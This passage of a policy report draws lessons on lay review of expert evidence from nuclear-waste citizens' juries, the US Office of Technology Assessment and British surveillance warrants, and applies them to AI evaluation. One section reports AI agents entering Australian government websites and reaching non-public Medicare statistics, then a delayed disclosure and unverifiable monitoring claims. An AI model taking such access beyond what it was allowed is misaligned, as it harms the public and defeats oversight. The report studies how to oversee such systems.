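The government turned to citizens' juries for that last task. newDemocracy (2017), the foundation that designed the process, recalls a worry that hardly anyone would read the commission's report, which would leave the debate to committed supporters and opponents. Another worry was that people did not trust government agencies to judge public feedback neutrally and expected them to ignore it.

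The first jury had about 50 members, who met for four days in June and July 2016 and wrote a guide to the parts of the report that everyone needed to discuss. More than 200 public information sessions followed across the state. The second jury, of about 350, met for six days over three weekends in October and November. According to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*, this jury had to say under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the business.

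For both juries, the organisers invited randomly chosen households, then drew members from those who accepted so that the group resembled the population in characteristics such as age and sex. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* objects that this weighted the second jury towards people who had opted in. Almost any citizens' jury is self-selected in this way, since taking part is voluntary. But self-selection matters more on a subject like nuclear waste, where people with strong views may be keener to accept, and balancing for age and sex does not correct for that.

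The second jury was also far larger than the 20 to 40 people newDemocracy gives as typical. If its 350 jurors had shared six seven-hour days equally, with no witnesses, each would have had about seven minutes to speak.

### Who chose the witnesses

Jurors had a real say in which experts they heard, though other people drew up the list. According to newDemocracy (2017), a steering committee identified the experts with considerable input from government employees, and an oversight committee also took part. A reference group of interested organisations, including the Conservation Council and the business group Business SA, advised DemocracyCo, the company that ran the sessions.

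InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) reports that jurors next wrote down their questions and the kinds of information they wanted. Each then received five red stickers to put beside the names of the witnesses they preferred. After the vote, DemocracyCo invited three more witnesses without asking the jury for explicit consent.

Jurors and organisers gave different explanations for this. One juror, Joanne Waters, said DemocracyCo had proposed evening up the number of witnesses for and against the facility. Brett Aylen, an architect, thought the facilitators wanted more pro-nuclear witnesses and felt "a little bit manipulated". DemocracyCo's chief executive, Emma Lawson, said she had compared the votes with the jurors' own questions and found gaps. Jurors had wanted to understand the financial modelling but had not picked anyone who could explain it, or anyone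 to cover regulation or the effects of radiation on health.

Lawson's reason was good, because the most popular witnesses can easily fail to cover an important question, particularly if each juror assumes that someone else's stickers will cover it. But DemocracyCo announced its power to add names only after the jurors had voted, so it looked like a correction of their choice. Aylen told InDaily that he would have found it more acceptable if he had known in advance.

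The interested organisations disagreed too. Nigel McBride of Business SA thought that the process overrepresented anti-nuclear views but that DemocracyCo had behaved neutrally. Craig Wilkins of the Conservation Council complained that the government had taken a method meant for far fewer than 50 people and made the group seven times larger without adding enough time or resources.

### A price that nobody had paid

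The commission's economic case came mainly from a report by two consultancies, Jacobs and MCM. They had to estimate what foreign governments would pay for a service that nobody had ever sold. They assumed a country would pay roughly what it would cost to build its own repository, then subtracted the cost of packing the waste and shipping it to Australia. This gave a central price of $1.75 million a tonne.

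Parliament hired a separate team of nuclear consultants, NECG, to check this work. NECG's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report Commercial Model* (2016) compared the price with the cost at three price levels. The first three columns below come from that review and are in 2015 Australian dollars, excluding royalties, which would go to the state's own fund. The last column multiplies the margin by the 138,000 tonnes of used fuel that the consultants expected, with no discount for money that arrives decades later.

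| Price per tonne | Cost per tonne | Margin per tonne | Margin on 138,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | $1.053 million | $1.447 million | about $200 billion |
| $1.75 million | $1.053 million | $0.697 million | about $96 billion |
| $1 million | $1.053 million | –$0.053 million | about –$7 billion |

A price 40% below the central estimate would eliminate the margin. A juror can see how much depends on that price, and ask which country had offered to pay it, without knowing any geology.

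NECG judged the estimates of what clients would pay to be "overly general and optimistic". Jacobs and MCM had taken some figures from countries that might never be customers, and combined national cost estimates that were hard to compare. Many potential clients could also wait, because they could store used fuel safely and cheaply at their own power stations for decades. Even Hood, who supported further investigation, conceded that questions about the commission's market share were reasonable.

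Critics also doubted the authors' independence. Charles McCombie and Neil Chapman of MCM held leading positions in Arius, an association that promotes shared international repositories. Goldman's test of interests gives a novice reason to be careful, although few people outside that circle had studied such repositories in depth. NECG's consultants also worked in the nuclear industry, so hostility to the industry probably doesn't explain their criticism. But they had their own interest in recommending more studies, since consultants carry out such studies.

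### The verdict and what followed

The jury delivered its report to Jay Weatherill, the state premier, on 6 November. Two-thirds of its members opposed taking the waste "under any circumstances", while the rest would have pursued the idea under certain conditions. The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists the main concerns as economics, trust, safety and the lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal elders.

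Jurors wrote that the economic forecasts rested on unsubstantiated assumptions. Many also doubted that the state government could manage such a project or keep its promises. The jurors wanted the government to accept that Aboriginal elders had already refused consent. That refusal came after British nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s had contaminated Aboriginal land in the South Australian outback.

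Weatherill first responded that the debate was not over, since he had to consider all the community's views. This was reasonable, because the jury only advised him and voters had elected him to decide. But he was replying to people who already expected the government to ignore them. A week later he proposed a statewide referendum, with a veto for the affected Aboriginal community even if voters approved. He wanted the opposition's support for a referendum, but the opposition had just declared itself against the repository. By June 2017 he had dropped the plan. That October, every member of the parliamentary committee except Hood concluded that the state should not proceed.

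It is hard to say how much the jury contributed to this outcome. The jury probably made opposing the repository politically safer, but the plan also needed support from both main parties, which it had lost.

### Did the jury find a flaw, or did it distrust the messenger?

On one reading, ordinary people had found a serious weakness in an expert report. The timing of NECG's review supports this. It came out on 11 November, five days after the verdict, so the jurors could not have been repeating it. NECG thought it "premature" to judge the project's commercial viability from the Jacobs and MCM report alone. Parliament's committee later took up the criticism, and NECG's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report* (2019) quotes the committee's conclusion that many of the report's assumptions "might need to be reconsidered".

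Juror Diana Mieglich, who was comfortable with the extra witnesses, told InDaily that the jury had heard too little about constitutional questions. NECG also found gaps in the legal and political groundwork. The project would need new national laws and an arrangement for paying for a nuclear accident, which a state cannot provide by itself.

On the other reading, jurors who distrusted the government chose witnesses who confirmed their doubts. Critics can point out that the jurors rejected the modelling without having selected anyone to explain it. They can also cite a government survey, mentioned by Hood, in which 43% of people supported a facility and 20% were undecided. Hood suggested that support could therefore reach 63%, though by the same arithmetic opposition could reach 57%. The survey does not show that the jury was biased. Jurors might have differed from the survey's respondents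 because of what they heard over six days or because of who had volunteered. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed to ask jurors the survey's questions before they heard any evidence.

Distrust was sometimes reasonable. A repository's safety depends on competent regulation over a very long time, and NECG noted that Australia's nuclear regulator had never handled a project of this type or scale. Someone who doubted the state's ability to run large projects had reason to expect higher costs and more accidents. But distrust was a poor guide to questions for which there were test results, such as whether a shipping container would survive a crash.

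NECG's review supports the jury on economics, but it does not support rejecting the project "under any circumstances". NECG considered the report an acceptable starting point for further work, and said that wider benefits such as jobs might justify the project even if direct profits were small. Hood argued that having too little information to say yes was not the same as a definite no. That is a fair criticism of anyone who voted no only because of the modelling, but a juror who thought the elders' refusal settled the matter could consistently say no at any price. Hood cited the head of a native title organisation who thought majority Aboriginal support was possible, but the possibility of future support does not amount to consent.

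The plan involved six years of preliminary work, costing several hundred million dollars, before the state decided whether to invest. NECG instead recommended a series of "decision gates", starting with questions that were cheap to answer and could end the project, such as whether any country wanted the service. That option would have suited people who found the case unproven but did not oppose the project in principle.

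### Experts in Scottish juries on wind farms

The South Australian dispute over witnesses is part of a wider problem, because whoever chooses a jury's witnesses may have a great deal of influence over the result. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed an Australian jury on the future of a road through a rainforest. Its members changed their minds more while taking in evidence than during the later discussion. This was a single jury of a dozen people, and the pattern may not be common.

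*Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015) reports on three juries that researchers in Scotland organised and studied closely between November 2013 and February 2014. The juries involved 47 people in total, with 15 to 18 members each, and the researchers chose places at different distances from existing or proposed wind farms. On the first Saturday, witnesses provided information and argued for and against onshore wind. The jurors returned two or three weeks later to deliberate among themselves. They had to propose and explain principles for deciding about wind farms, not approve or reject a particular one.

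In *Deliberative quality and expertise*, Drury, Elstub and colleagues analysed the arguments made in the three juries. The most useful finding for this report is that jurors tended to accept claims about the environment and health as good reasons without much challenge, but more often tested economic evidence against what they knew about their own area. They could compare economic claims with something familiar, such as a local business or a neighbour's job, whereas few could check a statement about carbon emissions. The extra scrutiny therefore does not show that the economic claims were worse.

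The South Australian jury seems to have behaved similarly. Its members challenged the economic forecasts with some success, but had not chosen a witness on radiation and health. A jury on AI might likewise question a developer's claims about jobs but not a claim about elicitation. Jurors' silence on a technical point is therefore weak evidence that the point is sound.

Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied the witnesses at the same Scottish juries. They warn that small deliberative bodies are highly open to manipulation if organisers handle witnesses and evidence badly. They also found very little earlier research on how organisers recruit experts or why experts agree to come. In *Experts and evidence in public decision making*, a review of ten such processes, Roberts and Lightbody (2017) add that the arrangements must be fair to witnesses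 as well as informative for jurors. An AI jury would depend heavily on treating witnesses fairly, because few people can speak about frontier evaluations from experience, and those who felt ambushed might refuse to return.

The rules below are practical inferences from three small juries in one country, not general laws about experts. The researchers did not test different ways of choosing witnesses in a controlled comparison.

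### Rules for choosing and questioning experts

1. The organisers should publish the whole selection procedure before jurors vote, including any power to add witnesses later. DemocracyCo's three additions caused more suspicion than they needed to.

2. Jurors should settle their questions first, and then make sure that at least one witness can answer each of them. A vote on names alone left the South Australian jury without anyone on the financial model.

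3. It is better to balance witnesses on each disputed claim than to count supporters and opponents. The price of storage needed a critic who understood the model. An equal number of pro-nuclear and anti-nuclear speakers could still have left the jury without one.

4. An independent team should examine the central piece of expert work before the jury meets. NECG's review arrived five days too late. A jury on an AI model should have a second evaluator's report at the start, with a list of the assumptions that change the result most.

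5. Every witness should declare paid work and campaigning on the subject. Jurors could then have heard MCM's consultants, who knew more than most people about shared repositories, and made allowance for Arius.

6. Someone with technical training should work for the jury and challenge the claims that its members are least able to test. The Scottish research suggests that these would often be claims about health and the environment. In an AI case they would include whether the evaluators got the model's best performance.

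7. The group should be small enough for members to put follow-up questions, and should have time between hearing the evidence and deciding. The Scottish juries had both. A government that wants hundreds of participants could run several small juries on the same question, with different witnesses, and see whether they agree.

8. The jury should vote separately on whether the experts have proved their case, what further evidence would change its mind, and whether it objects for reasons that no evidence would change. Weatherill would then have known how many of the two-thirds wanted better modelling and how many would have refused the waste at any price.

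## Legislators with their own experts: the US Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress had its own permanent experts, whereas South Australia's parliament had to hire consultants to check a single report. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and closed it in 1995. During that time, OTA published about 750 studies and papers under a board of twelve politicians. It worked only for the legislature, unlike the EU's scientific panel, which advises the executive.

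Members of Congress wanted the office because they relied on advice from the people they were supposed to oversee. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Representative Chuck Mosher thought the executive branch's experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". A committee that hears about an AI model only from its developer is likewise relying on the party it is supposed to oversee.

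### A board of politicians

The Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, with each party holding half the seats from each chamber. Neither party could win a vote alone, and the chair passed between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board had several powers:

- **Studies.** The chair of any congressional committee could request an assessment, as could the board itself, or the director after consulting it. Work began only if the board approved.
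- **Money.** Congress set OTA's budget each year. Within it, the director could spend up to $30,000 on a question without the board's approval.
- **The director.** The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him sooner.
- **Release.** The board had to approve each full assessment before OTA published it.
- **Evidence.** A majority could subpoena witnesses and documents. OTA apparently never used this power, according to Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*. Executive agencies had to give OTA any information it requested.

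In practice the board was not very demanding. *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner 1984), a critical study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that the board's meetings averaged less than an hour and that it usually approved proposals by acclamation. Members' aides and OTA's staff had already settled any disagreements.

Individual board members also sought influence despite the even split between the parties, and several placed their own aides on OTA's staff. In 1977 a Republican resigned from the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation", which Kennedy denied. The next director, Russell Peterson, insisted on choosing the staff himself, although Keiper reports that one senator threatened to halve the budget if he did. Politicians no longer chose the staff after that, though they still chose the questions OTA studied.

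### How OTA produced a report

A small team ran each study, with an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people that included scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumers. The panel usually met three times to criticise the work. Up to 100 outsiders might review a draft. The team could reject their criticisms, but the board received a memo listing the main ones with OTA's replies. A senator who could not follow the physics could therefore still see whether OTA had answered its critics, which Anderson considers a sign of responsible expertise.

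A full assessment took one to two years and cost about $500,000. In one of the most influential, in 1983, OTA reviewed the existing research on polygraphs, or lie detectors, and found no scientific support for using them to screen staff. In criminal investigations they detected lies better than chance, but with a considerable number of errors. Five years later Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs.

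OTA's reports set out a range of policies and what each might achieve, without recommending one. This kept the office acceptable to both parties and left decisions about trade-offs to legislators, whom voters could remove. One leading congressman found this approach frustrating and wanted "clear strategic advice" instead.

### A paper on missile defence in space

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defences that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". OTA commissioned Ashton Carter, a physicist and former employee, to study whether weapons in space could remove that threat.

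Carter had full access to classified information, but a layperson can follow much of his reasoning. A missile is easiest to destroy while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads. America's MX missile burned for about three minutes. Studies for the Defense Department showed that a missile of similar size could finish burning in under one minute if it carried a quarter less payload. The Soviet Union could therefore shorten the time available to the defence. It could also attack the satellites, or send bombers and cruise missiles instead.

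A defence of cities would have to be almost perfect as well. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 long-range land-based missiles, and most of them carried several warheads. A system that stopped 99% of the missiles would let 14 through.

Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, concluded that a near-perfect defence was so unlikely that the public should not expect one and the government should not base its policy on one. He treated the case for a less-than-perfect defence as unsettled, because it depended on the defence's purpose. OTA normally avoided recommending policies, but the first conclusion came close to doing so.

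OTA's board never approved the paper. OTA classed it as a background paper, which did not need approval. It cost $29,700, which was $300 below the director's spending limit. OTA sent it to board members on 23 April 1984, and Senator Larry Pressler released it the next day. On 25 April OTA's director, John Gibbons, read long passages from it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Many commentators understandably took it for OTA's official verdict.

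On 4 June the deputy defence secretary, William Taft, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper. The Defense Department said it contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The missile defence programme's study team and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had written detailed criticisms, as had the physicist Robert Jastrow and two colleagues.

Gibbons asked three outsiders to read the paper and the department's criticisms. They were Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defence. All three praised the paper and told Gibbons by telephone that he should not withdraw it. He reported this to the board in July, and OTA let the paper stand.

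### Was that a fair way to settle it?

Gibbons was right to give the reviewers the attack on Carter's paper as well as the paper itself. The board could not repeat Carter's analysis, and few congressional aides had the security clearance to read what he had read. But Gibbons ran the office under attack, and he chose the reviewers himself. Warner complains that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence and that Townes had opposed it publicly. Carter thanks Kent in the paper for his help. Perry became chair of OTA's advisory council, according to the office's annual report.

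None of this shows the reviewers were wrong. Kent and Perry had spent years in defence, and the programme's own scientists had at least as strong an interest in the outcome. Still, three telephone calls to people Gibbons had picked gave a senator who trusted the Pentagon little reason to change his mind.

The board could have asked each side to name a reviewer and had those two pick a third. It could also have asked the Pentagon to say, for each alleged error, whether correcting it would change the conclusion. A mistake about the power of a laser, for example, might not matter much if the Soviet Union could shorten its missiles' burn time anyway. Written answers would have let members see which objections remained. The same procedure would work for a dispute between an AI developer and an evaluator, provided the reviewers could examine the model.

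Warner suggested publishing an agency's comments alongside any report that relied on its information, as the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, already did. He also wanted the advisory panels to be able to veto reports they considered biased. That would have been a mistake, because the panels included interested parties who could have used the veto to suppress an unwelcome finding. Dissenting comments, which he also proposed, would have been enough to address bias.

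Members had even less evidence for judging critics' accusation that Carter had revealed secrets. An Army official had warned OTA that the draft contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, and OTA apparently did not ask those offices to clear it. Carter maintained that unclassified physics was enough to explain the subject. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to seek an FBI investigation, partly because it would have had to publicly identify the sensitive passages.

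Gibbons had seen a flaw in the procedure before Taft wrote to him. In a memo of 25 May, *TAB Review of OTA Documents*, Gibbons (1984) proposed that the board review any particularly controversial paper before release. Other papers that the board had not reviewed would have a warning on the front cover.

The dispute continued through two larger studies. The first appeared in 1985, and Representative Les Aspin thought it raised doubts about the $26 billion programme. A Pentagon spokesman rejected Aspin's conclusion without having seen the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*. The newspaper's *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that in 1988, after almost two more years of study, OTA concluded that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci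 rejected that report too. The 1984 review did not persuade the Pentagon, but it kept an unwelcome finding before the members of Congress who voted on the programme's funding.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 election and set out to shrink the government. In the new Congress, the House never formally appointed its half of OTA's board. Congress then stopped OTA's funding, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

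OTA's critics thought it cost too much. Its budget that year was $21.3 million. Supporters could point to its study of a plan for new Social Security computers, which, according to Keiper, offered options that saved Congress several hundred million dollars. That would have funded OTA for at least a decade, though one example does not show that most of its studies saved more than they cost.

Critics also said that OTA was too slow, since Congress often voted before an assessment was ready. The complaint was fair, and OTA had tried to address it with shorter papers. But the Carter paper was one of these, and the board had not reviewed it because OTA meant such papers to be quick. An office that evaluated AI would have to choose between speed and board review more often, because developers release new models every few months.

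Accusations of bias went back to the 1970s. In 1980, according to the history website Bunk, the journalist Donald Lambro called OTA's studies "duplicative, frequently shoddy, not altogether objective, and often ignored". Its reports on industrial policy annoyed Republicans, and those on deregulation annoyed Democrats. Complaints from both parties make it harder to argue that OTA served one of them, though they don't prove that its reports were fair.

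The main argument for closing OTA in 1995 was that it duplicated work that the GAO, the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies or universities could do. A House subcommittee had examined the office in 1978 and concluded that no other part of the legislature could duplicate it. The GAO's later output supports that conclusion. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, whereas OTA in its mature years had published 20 to 30 reports a year.

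### What Congress uses now

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which began with 49 analysts and planned to grow to 140. The House voted the same year to spend $6 million on reviving OTA, but the final budget left the money out. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, proposed a successor called the Technology Assessment Service. In April 2026 the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026), a campaign group, argued again that Congress needs technical advice, citing the spread of AI as a reason.

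Congress never repealed the act that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. But the act has important gaps for AI. It forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, so the office could not test models itself, although it could hire an evaluator such as METR. The act requires executive agencies, but not companies, to supply information. The board could subpoena a developer's documents, but the act does not mention access to a product such as an unreleased model.

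A revived office would also need steadier funding than the original had. Politicians who control an evaluator's budget can close it when they dislike its findings, or just to save money. Companies could pay part of the office's costs, as they do for Cambridge's biohazards committee, as long as they have no say in whom the office employs.

### OpenAI before an Australian committee

On 6 October 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about agents that had entered at least five government websites. On 18 June one of them had reached non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI learnt of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

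The committee had 12 members from the Labor and Liberal parties and the independents, and the Labor MP Jo Briskey chaired it. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Australian committees can normally summon witnesses and documents, but a summons is hard to enforce against an executive in California.

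The members didn't need technical training to get useful answers from Kwon. He apologised, called OpenAI's response "not good enough" and promised to report future breaches immediately, even with incomplete information. He also supported mandatory reporting. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed when someone suggested the government might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. That may have been his most useful admission, because it showed how much the government depended on the company for information.

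Members could not check most of Kwon's other answers. He said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites. The company was still searching about 50 petabytes of its records, using its own AI models to do much of the reading. He also said OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, and had therefore been able to tell New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. New South Wales could confirm when OpenAI had contacted it, but not how many incidents the monitoring had missed.

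Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The more often the search misses a breach, the less reassuring that result is.

The government started its own investigation of the Medicare breach and a review of its computer systems. Investigators can compare OpenAI's account with the portal's records, if those are complete, but they cannot look for breaches in OpenAI's files unless the company lets them. A committee with technical staff could have asked both companies to let an outsider hide records of known breaches among the files, run the same search, and report how many of them the search found.

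## Judges who review secret technical evidence: surveillance warrants in Britain

The Australian committee questioned OpenAI in public. That was a good way to find out when the company noticed a breach, but not exactly how a model had broken in, because criminals could use the answer. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons raise the same difficulty, which is also one objection to showing such results to a citizens' assembly.

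In Britain, an intelligence agency that wants to tap someone's phone or hack a laptop needs a judge to approve the warrant after reading the secret case for it. The judges are lay reviewers of the technical evidence, because they have no training in what a piece of hacking software will collect.

### The double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally decides whether to issue an interception warrant, and a judge called a judicial commissioner then decides whether to approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) calls this the "double lock". For some other powers, a senior officer takes the minister's place.

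All the commissioners must be serving or former senior judges. The prime minister appoints them for three years on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor and the country's most senior judges. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the prime minister can dismiss a commissioner who is made bankrupt or sent to prison, but any other removal needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament. A minister therefore can't simply replace a judge for refusing a warrant, although a judge who wants another term needs the prime minister's agreement.

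The judge reviews the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary on a ground that the Act allows, such as national security, and whether the intrusion is proportionate to what the agency hopes to achieve. The judge applies the principles of judicial review, in which courts usually ask whether an official acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the court would have made the same decision. The Act also requires the judge to take enough care to protect privacy, which encourages a closer review.

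A judge who refuses a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide, unless the Commissioner was the judge who refused. In an emergency the minister can issue the warrant first, and a judge must review it by the end of the third working day afterwards. If the judge refuses, the warrant lapses, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the judge may order it to destroy what it collected. Anything the agency did under the warrant before it lapsed remains lawful.

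### Five technical advisers

The judges can consult the Technology Advisory Panel. IPCO's page *Technology Advisory Panel* lists five members. Three are professors of computing or probability, including the chair, Dame Muffy Calder of Glasgow University. The other two, John Davies and Duncan Attwell, have worked for government agencies and the security industry. The proposal that led to the panel called for members with very high security clearance, because they would need to understand the agencies' secret systems and plans.

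Part 8 of the Act lets the Commissioner direct the panel to advise on how new technology affects surveillance and on ways to intrude less on privacy. The panel can also advise him or ministers on its own initiative. Part 8 gives panel members the judges' powers to obtain information. The panel reports to the Commissioner every year and sends ministers a copy. Its published report for 2024 lists the subjects it worked on and the agencies it visited but leaves out its advice. IPCO considers much of the advice too sensitive to publish, and the Commissioner decides which samples to release.

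Calder says in Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* that inspectors may know what they want to find out but not how the technology works, so panel members on inspections can "help them phrase the question, or indeed understand the answer". The panel at first hoped to measure how much different kinds of surveillance intrude on privacy, for example by comparing the amount of data and the period it covers. Calder came to think that too much depends on context, and she doubts that anyone will ever have such a measure. Proportionality therefore remains a matter of judgement, however good the technical advice is.

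The panel is small for its task. Each member has a contract for 20 days a year, while the three main intelligence agencies had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024–25. The judges decide when to consult the panel, which can also offer unrequested advice, but only on matters it knows about. In January 2025 the home secretary reportedly issued a secret notice against Apple, which then stopped offering British users its strongest encryption service for stored data. Computer Weekly understands that the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, approved the notice without consulting the panel. IPCO won't confirm that the notice exists.

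The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges also consider secret applications, has both legal and technical advisers, known as amici, or friends of the court. The British panel advises only on technical matters, and the judges take legal advice from IPCO's own staff. For example, an engineer can tell the judges that a hacking tool would also collect a family's photographs, and a lawyer can then advise them on whether the law permits that.

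### Thirteen refusals

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts 363,656 warrants and authorisations that year and 13 refusals by judges. Comparing the two numbers would be misleading because 95% of the total were permissions to obtain communications data, such as records of who called whom, and judges rarely review these. The table covers the kinds of application for which the report gives both the number judges considered and the number they refused.

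| Application | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception of communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted hacking of equipment | 3,036 | 8 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |
| Holding a class of large personal datasets | 90 | 1 |
| All others | 886 | 0 |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 |

That is one refusal for every 555 applications. Judges also asked for clarification in 93 cases. In most of these, the judge approved the application after the applicant supplied enough information or revised it.

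A sceptic can put the low refusal rate down to deference. The judge hears only the agency's side and cannot check its technical claims, so nearly always says yes. A defender can reply that agencies write better applications because they know a judge will read them. The refusal rate is compatible with both explanations. If judges never refuse a sound application, then

refusal rate = q × d

where q is the share of applications that deserve refusal and d is the probability that a judge catches one. The rate in 2024 was 0.18%. That would result if 0.2% of applications were bad and judges caught 90% of them, or if 18% were bad and judges caught 1%. Vigilant judges with few bad applications would have let one or two through in 2024. Deferential judges with many would have let through nearly 1,300.

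There is some evidence that applications improve before a judge formally considers them. Shortly before new rules on large datasets took effect in October 2024, the agencies showed IPCO some draft applications, and it objected to how they had defined the categories of data. A flaw that an agency corrects at that stage is never counted as a refusal. IPCO has also overruled MI5, which argued that judges did not need to know how far back its requests to American companies for stored data would reach. IPCO used its legal powers to make MI5 tell them. These examples make complete deference unlikely, but they don't show how many bad applications judges miss.

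Better data could distinguish the two explanations:

- **A blind second review.** Cleared lawyers could re-examine 200 approved applications, mixed with some refused ones, without knowing the outcomes. If judges were missing nearly all of a large number of bad applications, the lawyers should find about 36 among the 200. If judges were catching most of a small number, the lawyers would probably find none.
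- **Test applications.** The Commissioner could slip in invented applications with deliberate flaws and count how many the judges caught. This would measure d directly.
- **Old drafts.** Judges began reviewing interception warrants in the second half of 2018, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. If review improved the applications, the agencies' own lawyers should have started rejecting or rewriting more of them around then.
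- **The results of judges' questions.** IPCO does not separate the cases in which an agency explained itself better from those in which it asked for less. Only a narrower warrant shows that the judge changed what the agency could do.
- **Differences between judges.** If judges receive similar applications and one questions ten times as many as another, at least one of them is probably too strict or too lenient.

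### Errors, missing documents and a false account

IPCO's inspectors check how agencies use their powers after approval. They carried out 393 inspections in 2024, and the three intelligence agencies recorded 333 errors, up from 222 the year before. These counts are hard to interpret because the agencies report most errors themselves. MI5's errors with large personal datasets rose from 43 to 113 after it began checking more carefully why staff had searched them, and most were typing mistakes. But at the National Crime Agency, interception errors rose from 18 to 47, partly because of training problems and failures to follow guidance. IPCO found that no error in 2024 met the legal definition of a serious one, which requires significant harm or prejudice to somebody.

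Inspections also uncover problems that the agencies do not regard as errors. In 2023 inspectors found that MI5 had arranged for companies to hand over communications data voluntarily, although an official code required agencies not to invite this. MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, argued that existing laws made the practice transparent enough to the people concerned. Leveson called that "wholly unrealistic" and recorded an error. He also accepted that the rule was hard to follow strictly, and the government has since removed the rule.

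Inspectors can do this only if they get the documents. After an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, IPCO asked for papers that some applications had cited. The foreign secretary refused in July 2024, saying they were outside IPCO's remit, and the department offered a summary of his conclusions instead. No public authority had refused the Commissioner a document before. Leveson used his power to compel disclosure, and a new foreign secretary handed the papers over that September.

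An agency's false statement can be harder for overseers to deal with than its refusal to answer. Computer Weekly recounts a BBC report that MI5 gave the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) false information about its handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent, and that IPCO changed a draft report as a result. IPCO said that MI5 had misled it. MI5 also gave false evidence about the case to two courts. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct. The investigator was independent of MI5 but not of IPCO, where they were deputy commissioner.

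This case weakens the argument that agencies behave well because they expect review. The reviewers had clearance and could demand documents, yet they accepted an untrue account. A technical adviser might notice an impossible claim about software, but would be no better than anyone else at detecting a plausible lie about what an officer said. Reviewers need to compare the agency's account with records made at the time to catch that kind of lie.

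### Reviewing a secret AI evaluation

In a similar procedure for AI, an official could decide whether to allow a model's release, and a small group of lay reviewers with security clearance could approve or reject that decision. The reviewers would read the full evaluation, including the dangerous parts. They could be protected from dismissal, as the judges are, but they need not be judges, because how much risk the public should bear is only partly a legal question. Security vetting would exclude some people, so the group would be less representative than one chosen by lot.

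Legislators would have to decide how closely the reviewers should examine the official's decision. The same evidence might make it reasonable either to release a model or to hold it back. Reviewers who asked only whether the official had been reasonable would approve either decision, leaving the choice to the official. If Parliament wanted the reviewers to set the level of acceptable risk, it would have to tell them to make the decision afresh themselves.

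The reviewers' advisers should be independent of the developer. Academics could fill some places, but few of them know how a frontier company works internally, so the reviewers might also need former employees. IPCO publishes a register of its panel members' interests, and an AI panel could do the same and bar anyone who still holds shares in a developer. The panel should also see a list of every pending case, so that it can offer advice before the reviewers ask. No one at a secret review would speak for the people a model might harm, so the reviewers should instruct one adviser to argue against release.

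The emergency procedure could be useful for restricting access to models. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the order lasted 18 days. Under a version of the British rule, it would have lapsed unless independent reviewers had approved it within about three working days. The procedure would be much less suitable for an urgent release, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas a judge can order an agency to destroy intercepted messages.

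After each review, the public should be told that it took place, what kinds of evidence the reviewers read, and whether the withheld material affected the result. A statement might read: "We saw all the results. The published summary omits the test tasks and one finding. That finding made us more concerned, so we required an extra safeguard." The terms for some embedded evaluators already let them say how a company's redactions affect their conclusions. Leveson does something similar in his annual reports. He used to write separately to the prime minister about matters too sensitive to print, and he states in the 2024 report that he did not need to this time.

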